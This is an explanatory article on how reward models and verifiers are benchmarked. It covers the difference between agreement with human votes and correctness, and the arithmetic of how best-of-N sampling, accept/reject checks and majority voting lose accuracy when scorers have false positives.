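The oldest of six widely used benchmarks, *RewardBench* (2024), has a better and a worse answer to each of 2,985 prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the pairs with sets of four answers, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example, varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. JudgeBench collects pairs from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part based on human votes and another based on known correctness. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a scorer given the reference answer can mark a single answer right or wrong.

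| Benchmark | Where the answers come from | What decides which is better | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Older chat benchmarks, deliberately misleading answers, sound and buggy code, refusals | Existing preference labels with a check by hand; for code, the presence of a bug | A mixture |
| RewardBench 2 | 20 language models, some with orders to make subtle mistakes, and a few people | Depends on the category: two language models that agree, a program, a majority vote with a check by hand, a rubric, or the way the answer was produced | Mostly correctness |
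| RM-Bench | One language model writing right and wrong answers in several styles | Code tests and reference answers; for chat, people who checked the planted errors | Correctness, and resistance to style |
| JudgeBench | Attempts by one model at questions from existing test sets | The test sets' own answers and code tests | Correctness |
| PPE, votes | 20 chat models | 6,120 visitors to a public voting site | Approval |
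| PPE, correctness | Four language models, with 32 attempts at each prompt | The answer keys and code tests of five existing test sets | Correctness |
| VerifyBench | 22 language models | At least two people with the reference answer in front of them | Correctness, given a reference answer |

*RewardBench* is meant to be a single test of everything a preference model does, so it mixes two kinds of pairs. The paper's summary describes pairs with "subtle, but verifiable reasons" for preferring one answer, such as a bug or a wrong fact, but the chat pairs come largely from collections of preference judgements.

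Correctness labels also vary in quality. For RewardBench 2's mathematics items, Malik and colleagues started from a majority vote among model answers, then checked every item by hand. For factuality, two language models judged each answer separately, and the team kept the answers on which both agreed, with spot checks. If both models miss an error, the false answer is labeled accurate, and a scorer built on a similar model may get credit for missing the same error.

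RewardBench is now a poor guide even to preference models in general. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance on it as close to saturation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 leading open models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve. It also traced 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench to the same base model or very similar training data.

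Yan and colleagues compared scorers on VerifyBench, which has one right and one wrong answer to each of its 1,000 questions. It can therefore also test whether a scorer that isn't given a reference answer rates the right answer higher. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a general preference model, scored 93.3% on RewardBench but 63.5% on these pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model for mathematics, scored 82.1% on RewardBench and 78.0% on the same pairs. Anyone choosing between the two by their RewardBench scores would have picked the one that was worse at identifying correct answers.

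VerifyBench also shows how much the reference answer contributes. The language model Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of single answers correctly with the reference and 78.9% without it. Eleven of the twelve LLM judges lost between 5.6 and 19 points without it, and the exception was the smallest, which was already scoring below chance. Yan and colleagues made a harder version from answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judge scored 72.6% on this version, only 1.7 points more than a program that rejected every answer would score, because 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

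### What an average can hide

RewardBench 2's headline figure is a plain average of six categories. Besides factuality, mathematics and safety, they are precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), focus (staying on topic) and ties, where several answers are equally good and the scorer should put all of them above the wrong ones. These are results that Malik and colleagues published for five scorers, in per cent:

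| Scorer | Average | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
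| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 68.8 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 91.8 | 97.6 | 76.5 |

Claude Opus 4 and INF-ORM have the same average. Claude is 8.6 points better on factuality and 5 points better on mathematics, and INF-ORM makes up the difference on safety, focus and ties. Claude is therefore the better scorer for someone who wants to know whether answers are right. The scorer with the highest average is 12 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics.

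The model in the last row is closely related to the one that marked the cat answers. Its average of 73.9 depends heavily on safety and focus, where it scores about 95. On factuality and mathematics it averages 66, so it puts a wrong answer first about a third of the time. Developers need to notice a weak category before they can compensate for it with separate checks, like those the RewardAgent system uses for facts and instructions.

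An RM-Bench average can hide how poorly a scorer does when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The benchmark's easy pairs give the right answer the more elaborate style, its normal pairs match the styles, and its hard pairs give the wrong answer the more elaborate style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report nearly equal averages for Internlm2-20b-reward (72.1%) and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (72.2%). On the hard pairs, the first scores 62.8% and the second 47.8%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

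### Votes and correct answers in PPE

PPE is the most useful of the six for telling approval from correctness, because it measures the same scorers on both. Its first part is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The prompts cover more than 121 languages. A scorer's result is the share of votes, excluding ties, in which it prefers the answer the visitor chose.

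The second part has 2,555 prompts from five test sets: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (obeying precise instructions). Each prompt comes with 32 answers from a single language model, 81,760 in all, and the test set's answer key or code tests label each one right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that the model almost always or almost never got right, then drew five pairs from each remaining prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. Since one model wrote both answers in a pair, a scorer can't succeed by favouring answers from the better model. The wrong answers are also the model's own mistakes, which are closer than planted errors to the errors a scorer has to catch in use.

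The scores from 2024 are out of date as a guide to which scorer to use, but they show how far the two targets can diverge:

| Scorer in 2024 | Agreement with votes | Correctness, average | GPQA | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 55% | 74% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 57% | 52% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 57% | 49% |
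| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 55% | 44% |
| Rule: the longer answer wins | 59.8% | 46% | 48% | 31% |

Athene-RM-70B, the best preference model on correctness, got 69% on average, but only 59% on GPQA, where a coin would get 50%. Several others were close to or below 50% on code. (Frick and some of his co-authors had also worked on Athene, although the answer keys leave little room for favouritism.)

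The rule in the last row picks the longer answer without considering its content. It agreed with voters more often than either Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, or OffsetBias, the second-best preference model on correctness. A scorer can therefore agree with about 60% of human votes without any ability to tell whether answers are right. On code, the longer answer was right in only 31% of pairs. Unless many pairs tied in length, always choosing the shorter program would have scored about 69% and at least matched every preference model in the table except OffsetBias.

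Frick and colleagues also tested LLM judges. Claude 3.5 averaged 68% on correctness with one benchmark's judging prompt and 59% with another's. A published score for an LLM judge therefore applies only to that model with that prompt, and a judge with a new prompt has to be measured again.

### Nine scorers and nine trained models

To find out which of these numbers predict something useful, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, changing only the preference model used for each. The original Llama model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Chatbot Arena users supplied 7,000 of the prompts, and the rest came from MMLU-Pro and MATH. None of them appear in PPE. Each preference model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, its highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became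 the "rejected" one. The team trained a copy on each set of pairs by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy to favour chosen answers over rejected ones without running a reward model during training.

For six days in September 2024, the nine copies competed on Chatbot Arena with one another and with three unaltered Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were reading, and the team converted the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B rated highest of the nine, at 1216. The untrained model was rated 1178, and a 38-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine preference models produced copies rated between 1172 and 1176, so training with them brought no gain in approval.

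Agreement with the votes in PPE predicted these ratings better than correctness did. Calculated from the published tables, the correlation with the final rating is about 0.71 for agreement with votes and 0.60 for average correctness. For example, the larger of the two InternLM2 models was better on correctness (63% against 60%) but slightly worse on votes (61.0% against 62.1%), and visitors rated its copy 31 points lower. OffsetBias is an exception, since it agreed poorly with voters but trained the fourth most popular copy.

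Nine models are too few to tell how large the advantage is. A correlation of 0.71 from nine points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Frick and colleagues also tried many combinations of metric and subject, which makes the best one look better than it is. They tested one base model and one training method, and they say other methods may put different demands on a scorer.

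The direction of the result is easier to trust, because the final test was also a vote by visitors to the same website. A scorer that predicts visitors' votes should be good at training a model that wins them. The ratings don't measure how many answers were right, so they can't show which scorer would have made the policy more accurate. Frick and colleagues explain the weaker correlation the same way, writing that "correctness and human preference do not necessarily align".

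Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven test sets, most of them with known answers, so the comparison mostly measured correctness. A model's average on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices, and the factuality category predicted that quality best. The contrast suggests choosing a benchmark that measures what the job requires. Someone who wants a popular chatbot should look at agreement with votes, and someone who wants fewer wrong answers should look at correctness.

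Even when a benchmark measures the right thing, its scores are less predictive if the scorer will be used to train a policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 trained policies of about the same quality, as long as the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. When they came from different families, reward models near the top of the benchmark often failed to improve the policy.

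### Voting sites and style control

Chatbot Arena's public ranking measures approval too, with whole models in place of single answers. In August 2024, its team published a method called style control in the post *Does Style Matter?*. The ordinary rating gives each model a strength $\beta$ and applies the Bradley–Terry formula. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

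$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot \Delta s\big)$$

Here $\Delta s$ records how much longer answer A is than answer B and how many more headings, lists and bold passages it has. The weight voters give to each of these features is $\gamma$. The votes determine $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together. If one model's usual extra length contributes 0.2 to the sum, that model will win about 55% of votes against an equally strong rival. Style control attributes this advantage to length and rates the two models as equally strong.

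The correction covers only the listed features. Flattery, a confident tone and errors that voters don't notice still affect $\beta$, so a style-controlled rating measures approval, though of a less superficial kind. When Frick and colleagues compared PPE with style-controlled ratings of their nine copies, the correlations with human votes fell slightly and those with correctness didn't change.

Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that Meta released in April 2025, shows what can happen when a developer tries to win such votes. Meta's announcement gave an Arena rating of 1417 for what it called an experimental chat version, which was not the version people could download. The site's operators then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that the rated model had been customised to optimise for human preference. They also ranked the downloadable version,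 which placed far lower. The votes for the experimental version were real, but they measured how much visitors liked its answers. They were no evidence about the released model, and weak evidence that either version was right more often than its rivals.

### How far preference models have closed the gap

Preference models have become much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones since 2024. The scorers below all have about eight billion parameters, and the figures are percentages:

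| Scorer | Year | PPE votes | PPE correctness | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 2024 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| The same, with more training pairs | 2025 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 96.0 | 86.5 |
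| DRM-Multi-8B | 2026 | 62.5 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 68.8 | 65.6 |

The best Skywork model ranks 87% of PPE's right-wrong pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the leader in 2024. On JudgeBench it comes close to OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons through each problem before judging it and scores 86.2% at its highest effort setting. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the Skywork model scores well above o3-mini, 79.9% to 67.5%. It was trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the case that a good preference model can also be a fair judge of correctness is now much stronger.

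The team's labelling method probably explains much of the gain. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. Human annotators labelled a small part under a strict protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Language models labelled the rest, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and reward models helped filter the data.

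The team tested the human part separately. It started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across its benchmarks and added comparisons labelled in three ways. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what the user seemed to want, and 3.2 when they used the full protocol, which included search and other tools. In a related test, labels from language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. The team also found that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on the starting model.

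These gains are averages over benchmarks of both kinds, so they don't isolate correctness, but we would expect them if search and code execution help raters detect errors. A model trained on such labels is trained partly to predict correctness.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, provide a useful contrast. Their scorer produces a whole range of possible marks for each answer, to reflect the fact that people disagree. They trained one version on an older public collection of 569,000 rated answers and another on 273,000 preference pairs. Despite the new design, the two versions reach 63.8% and 62.5% on PPE correctness, about the level of 2024. (Their text places the first version above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench, but their own results table gives it 58.6%, against 59.8% and 64.8%.)

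The spread of marks helps a little in deciding when to distrust the scorer. When Wang, He and colleagues discarded the 30% of choices where the scorer was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points for PPE correctness and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The scorer's uncertainty about what people will like seems to predict its errors about preference better than its errors about correctness.

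Data is only part of the explanation. The Skywork models based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B learned from the same 26 million pairs, yet they differ by more than eight points on PPE correctness. Newer scorers aren't always better, either. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports 79.2% on RM-Bench for a 32-billion-parameter model and calls this state of the art, although the Skywork models had passed 90% the year before.

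The highest scores may also be inflated. PPE, RM-Bench and JudgeBench reuse questions from public test sets, and Frick and colleagues acknowledge that these may have leaked into training data. About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The first Llama-based Skywork V2 model leads the best earlier open reward model in the Skywork team's comparison by 17 points on RM-Bench but by only 7 on RewardBench 2. Leakage could explain the difference, but gains may also be harder to make on RewardBench 2.

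Agreement with human votes also has a limit. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they all sided with the majority equally often, each did so about 84% of the time, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. A scorer that always predicted the majority's choice would then match about 84% of individual votes. If Arena's visitors are similar, the best Skywork model, at 79.8%, is already near the limit. Correctness has no such limit, and on that measure the model still ranks about one pair in eight the wrong way round. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists RewardBench 2 as not yet saturated.

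### An audit with 400 pairs

A published score describes the benchmark's prompts and the models that answered them. To learn how a scorer does on its own questions, a team can run a small audit. It collects 400 prompts with reference answers and samples several answers to each from the policy that the scorer will mark in practice. After labelling them against the references, it keeps one right and one wrong answer per prompt, matched in length, layout and tone. Suppose the scorer gives the right answer the higher mark in 256 of the 400 pairs, or 64%. The 95% margin of error is

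$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{400}} \approx 0.047$$

so the true rate probably lies between 59.3% and 68.7%. The scorer does carry some information about correctness, but it prefers the wrong answer about a third of the time. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

Results for single subjects are much less certain. JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so a coding score of 60% has a margin of about 15 points. The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. Five pairs from each of 80 prompts would also make 400, but a scorer that misjudges one pair from a prompt is likely to misjudge the others, so the real margin would be wider.

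Two scorers can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. Suppose a second scorer gets 68%, and the two disagree on 60 pairs. The second is right on 38 of these and the first on 22. The difference is 4 points with a margin of error of about 3.8, so it is probably real, even though the scorers' separate ranges, each nearly 5 points either way, overlap.

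Style has to match, or the audit partly measures how style and correctness happen to correlate in the sample. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 ranks 88.9% of RM-Bench's easy pairs correctly and 42.1% of the hard ones. On an audit with 90% of its pairs like the easy ones and 10% like the hard ones, it would score 84%. With the proportions reversed, it would score 47%. On the normal pairs, where styles match, it scores 71.9%.

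The team can match style by having the same language model rewrite both answers, but rewriting can fix or introduce an error, so the team has to recheck the labels. A second set, in which the wrong answer is the more polished one, is also useful. Answers will differ in style when the scorer is in use, and this set tests the scorer on the case most likely to mislead a reader.

A good result in such an audit supports using the scorer to rank answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't supply a pass mark for a single answer. The post *Preference Proxy Evaluations* reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.68 for Athene-RM-70B, which Frick and colleagues calculated after rescaling the 32 scores for each prompt so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. The rescaling removes the arbitrary offset between prompts, but it requires all 32 answers, so a user with only one can't apply it.

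Even with a stable threshold, the chance that an accepted answer is right depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a threshold accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which is realistic for a scorer with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.65. If the policy is right on 80% of questions, then 56% of its answers are right and accepted and 8% are wrong and accepted, so an accepted answer is right 88% of the time. On harder questions, where the policy is right only 20% of the time, those shares become 14% and 32%, and an accepted answer is right 30% of the time. To set a pass mark, the team therefore has to label single answers as well as pairs, using questions as hard as those its users will ask, and repeat the measurement when the policy or the questions change.

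## Working out the loss when a scorer picks the best of many answers

A scorer can rank the right answer above the wrong one in 90% of pairs and still pick a wrong answer almost every time it chooses from a large sample. This can happen because pairwise accuracy averages over all the wrong answers, while best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring answer, so a few wrong answers with very high scores can decide the result.

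Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a question are confident but wrong and score highest, 45% are right and score in the middle, and 50% are plainly wrong and score lowest. Only the confident wrong answers outscore a right one, and they make up 5 of every 55 wrong answers, so pairwise accuracy is 50/55, or about 91%.

Best-of-N picks a right answer if the sample contains no confident wrong answer and at least one right one. The chance of drawing no confident wrong answer in N tries is $0.95^N$. That includes the cases in which all N answers are plainly wrong, which have probability $0.5^N$. The accuracy of best-of-N is therefore

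$$0.95^N - 0.5^N$$

An exact check needs only one right answer in the sample, so its accuracy is $1 - 0.55^N$.

| Answers sampled | Best-of-N with this scorer | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 65% | 70% |
| 4 | 75% | 91% |
| 16 | 44% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 4% | over 99.9% |

Accuracy rises at first because going from one answer to four cuts the chance that every answer is plainly wrong from 50% to 6%. Over the same range, the chance of drawing at least one confident wrong answer grows from 5% to 19%, and it reaches 96% at 64 answers.

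The scores are still informative at N = 64, but picking the highest-scoring answer wastes that information. Of the answers that score above the plainly wrong group, 45 in every 50 are right, so picking one of those at random would give a right answer 90% of the time.

### What an accepted answer is worth

Many systems use a check that accepts or rejects, and keep sampling until it accepts something. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the check accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Right accepted answers make up $pt$ of the total and wrong accepted answers make up $(1-p)f$, so

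$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, an accepted answer is right 69% of the time if the model gets 20% of its answers right, and 32% of the time if it gets 5% right. Resampling makes the check more likely to accept an answer, but it doesn't change these figures, because $p$, $t$ and $f$ are the same for each new answer.

Written as odds, the formula shows which kind of error matters more:

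$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Passing the check in the example multiplies the odds that an answer is right by nine. At $p = 0.05$, accepting every right answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 32% to only 34%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 49%. Reaching 95% would take a false positive rate of about one in 400.

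Two checks with the same difference $t - f$ can have different limits. At $p = 0.2$, a check with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ is limited to 69%, while one with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0$ reaches 100%, although the difference is 0.8 for both. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, write the remaining loss in terms of this difference, known as Youden's index, but their formula also depends on the overall acceptance rate.

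For a limited number of tries, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact result. If $s = pt + (1-p)f$ is the chance that the check accepts any one answer, and ending with no accepted answer counts as a failure, then picking at random among the accepted answers succeeds with probability

$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

At $p = 0.2$, the check above gives 18% accuracy with one try, 48% with four and 69% with sixteen. An exact check would give 20%, 59% and 97%. The gap is small at first, so a trial with few tries can make a check that passes wrong answers look reliable. Iyengar proves that false positives lower accuracy by at most $N \times f$. If $f$ is 1%, five tries lose at most five points, and the loss may become noticeable only at much larger $N$.

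All of this applies to one question at a time, so averages over a test set can mislead. Iyengar reports that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH test set 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On those, $p$ is close to zero, and nearly every answer an imperfect check accepts is wrong.

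### Programs that pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on computer programs. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests for the same tasks. The team accepted a program if it passed the original tests, and counted it as correct if it passed the fuller ones. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

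Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, passing programs were right less often than a single try from GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no number of tries would let those models catch up. Also scoring the models on the original tests would have hidden the problem, because every false positive would have counted as a success.

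Iyengar's measurements seem to point the other way, because a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs pass the tests. Both findings can hold if the stronger model writes few enough wrong programs to make up for this. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak one is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass. If the tests accept every right program, 97% of the strong model's passing programs are right, against 81% of the weak model's.

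Stroebl and colleagues then scored a right program as 1, finding no passing program as 0, and a wrong program that passed as a penalty of between 0 and 8. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of tries was often below ten. At an error penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models whose curves they compared. When the error penalty was high enough, the best number of tries was zero.

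The accepted-answer formula explains the last result. If accepted answers are right with probability $q$ and the penalty for an error is $c$, submitting one is worth $q - c(1-q)$ on average. That is positive only if $q$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% when the penalty is 4. With $q$ at 69%, submitting an accepted answer therefore loses value on average, however many tries it took to find.

Mixing easy and hard questions can make the best number of tries small but nonzero. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 5% of the time on the rest, and the check again has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. Accepted answers are right 97% of the time on the easy questions and 32% of the time on the hard ones. Most easy questions get an accepted answer within a try or two, so further tries mainly add accepted answers to hard questions. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises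 from 13% with one try to 31% with ten. If the penalty for an error is 1, the best number of tries is three. If the penalty is 4, the best number is one, and three tries give a slightly negative expected reward. Stroebl and colleagues found that most HumanEval tasks were likewise either very easy or very hard for a given model.

The size of the effect varies. For the Code Llama and Command models, errors among accepted programs rose slowly with more tries, so the best number of tries was much higher when errors did little harm. The team could not explain why these models differed. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. The models are now old and the tasks short, so the measurements are a poor guide to current systems. But the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any check with false positives.

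### The slope at the top of the score range

With a graded score, raising the acceptance threshold lowers both $t$ and $f$. Best-of-N behaves like a threshold that rises with N, since the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers usually comes from the top fraction of a per cent. For large N, the ratio that matters is therefore $t/f$ at a threshold so high that almost no wrong answer passes. This ratio is the slope of the ROC curve at its start, where the false positive rate is zero.

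Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that if this slope is $m$ and the curve starts at zero, the accuracy of best-of-N on a question approaches

$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}$$

This is the accepted-answer formula with $m$ in place of $t/f$. A slope of 20 gives a limit of 83% at $p = 0.2$, and a slope of 1 gives no gain over a single answer. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 100%. Sampling until an answer clears a very high threshold gives the same limits.

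The area under the curve, $A$, equals pairwise accuracy. It determines how often the chosen answer is right only when the scorer picks between two answers, in which case the probability is $p^2 + 2p(1-p)A$. The scorer from the three-group example has a pairwise accuracy of 10/11, and so does a second scorer that places 9 of every 11 right answers above all the wrong ones and orders everything else at random.

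| Answers sampled | Confident wrong answers score highest | Most right answers score highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 86% |
| 16 | 44% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 4% | nearly 100% |

The first two rows don't distinguish the scorers. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, one can't predict accuracy at large N from accuracy at small N without knowing the curve's shape near its start. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found that several language models used as scorers gave almost identical results up to best-of-3 and then diverged.

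Real preference models often have the dangerous shape. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored up to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, using six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2. Right answers scored higher on average in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases they scored higher on average but wrong answers varied more. If scores follow bell curves, the greater spread eventually wins, because the highest score among the wrong answers grows faster as the sample grows. With means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for right and wrong answers, and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the highest wrong score catches up at a sample size of roughly $N^\star$, where

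$$\ln N^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

For one of the reward models on GSM8K, the means were −2.8 and −4.0 and the standard deviations about 0.70 and 1.18. A question with these values would have a pairwise accuracy of about 81% and an $N^\star$ of about 22. The formula ignores how many answers are right, so $N^\star$ is only a rough estimate of where trouble starts.

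An average over many problems can hide the damage from reward hacking. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% for best-of-32 to 39.5% for best-of-8,192, but it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking. A fall is expected on these problems because they were selected for going wrong. The team's remedy fits two bell curves to the unlabelled scores and stops sampling near the estimated $N^\star$. For this scorer, at the largest sample size, it reduced computation by 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. For the reward model released with RewardBench 2, it reduced computation by 32% and raised accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%.

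A team can measure its own curve from one pool of labelled answers. *V-STaR* (2024) gives a formula for the purpose. Sort the $M$ answers to a question by score, from highest to lowest, and let $\alpha_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, counting from $i = 0$. If no scores tie, the accuracy of best-of-$k$ is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{M}{k}} \sum_{i=0}^{M-k} \binom{M-i-1}{k-1}\, \alpha_i$$

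Each term counts the samples of $k$ answers in which answer $i$ scores highest. If five answers, ranked from highest score to lowest, are right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong, the formula gives a 40% chance of selecting a right answer with one sample, 60% with best-of-2 and 70% with best-of-3. PPE has 32 labelled answers per prompt, which is enough to compute this curve up to best-of-32.

The pool has to be large enough to measure accuracy at the top of the score range. Among 100 answers to a question, the top 1% is a single answer, which is too few to estimate how often answers at that level are right. Iyengar's method fits a model of the scores to a small labelled pilot and uses it to choose how to spend a budget. Its choice came within 0.8 points of the best one in hindsight, but it predicted the results of picking the top-scoring answer at large N no better than extending a fitted curve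 did.

### Where voting and repeated scoring level off

Majority voting returns the most common final answer, so it needs no scorer. In the three-group example, it would return the right answer if the plainly wrong answers were spread over many different results, because the right answer, at 45%, would be the most common. But if 40% of a model's answers are right and 45% share the same mistake, sampling more answers makes majority voting more likely to return the mistake.

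Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that voting accuracy levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is right. In one test, a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. More than half the attempts were right on only 20% of the problems, so voting often succeeded because the wrong answers were scattered, even though they outnumbered the right ones. On GSM8K, a larger Llama model found a right answer to every problem, and voting accuracy levelled off at 87%.

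Combining votes with scores works better than using either alone. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a small scorer on answers labelled right or wrong and used it on 32 answers to each problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A single answer was right 51.9% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring answer (best-of-32) raised this to 60.8%, and plain voting raised it to 66.6%. Adding up the scores of attempts that gave the same answer, then choosing the answer with the largest total, reached 68.8%. A single wrong attempt with a high score can win best-of-N, but it rarely outscores a large group of attempts that agree. On GPQA's science questions, best-of-32 reached 63.9%, voting 63.5% and the combined method 65.0%.

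Scoring the same answers again helps only with errors that vary from one scoring to the next. If a scorer puts a certain wrong answer above a right one in 30% of its attempts, averaging many attempts will usually correct the order, but at 70% averaging makes the mistake nearly certain. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two language models score their own answers repeatedly. With 128 answers to choose from, the best method still levelled off an average of 14.3 points below the share of problems with at least one right answer. They estimate that with enough repetition, consistent errors account for 91% to 99% of ranking mistakes.

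Recent models would also gain from better selection. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of AI agents, the success rate rises by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1 when each gets five attempts instead of one. Achieving these gains requires a way to identify a successful attempt.

### When selection by a preference model is harmless

A preference model can't lower accuracy if every candidate is right. A team can therefore run an exact check first and let the preference model choose the clearest of the answers that pass. If the check is imperfect, some passing answers are wrong, and the preference model will tend to choose them if they are the most polished. It is safer to use the preference model only to decide which answers to check first, as Dughmi and colleagues do. A bad ranking then wastes checks but doesn't make a wrong answer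 pass. Choosing by preference is also harmless where correctness doesn't matter, as with drafts of a thank-you note.

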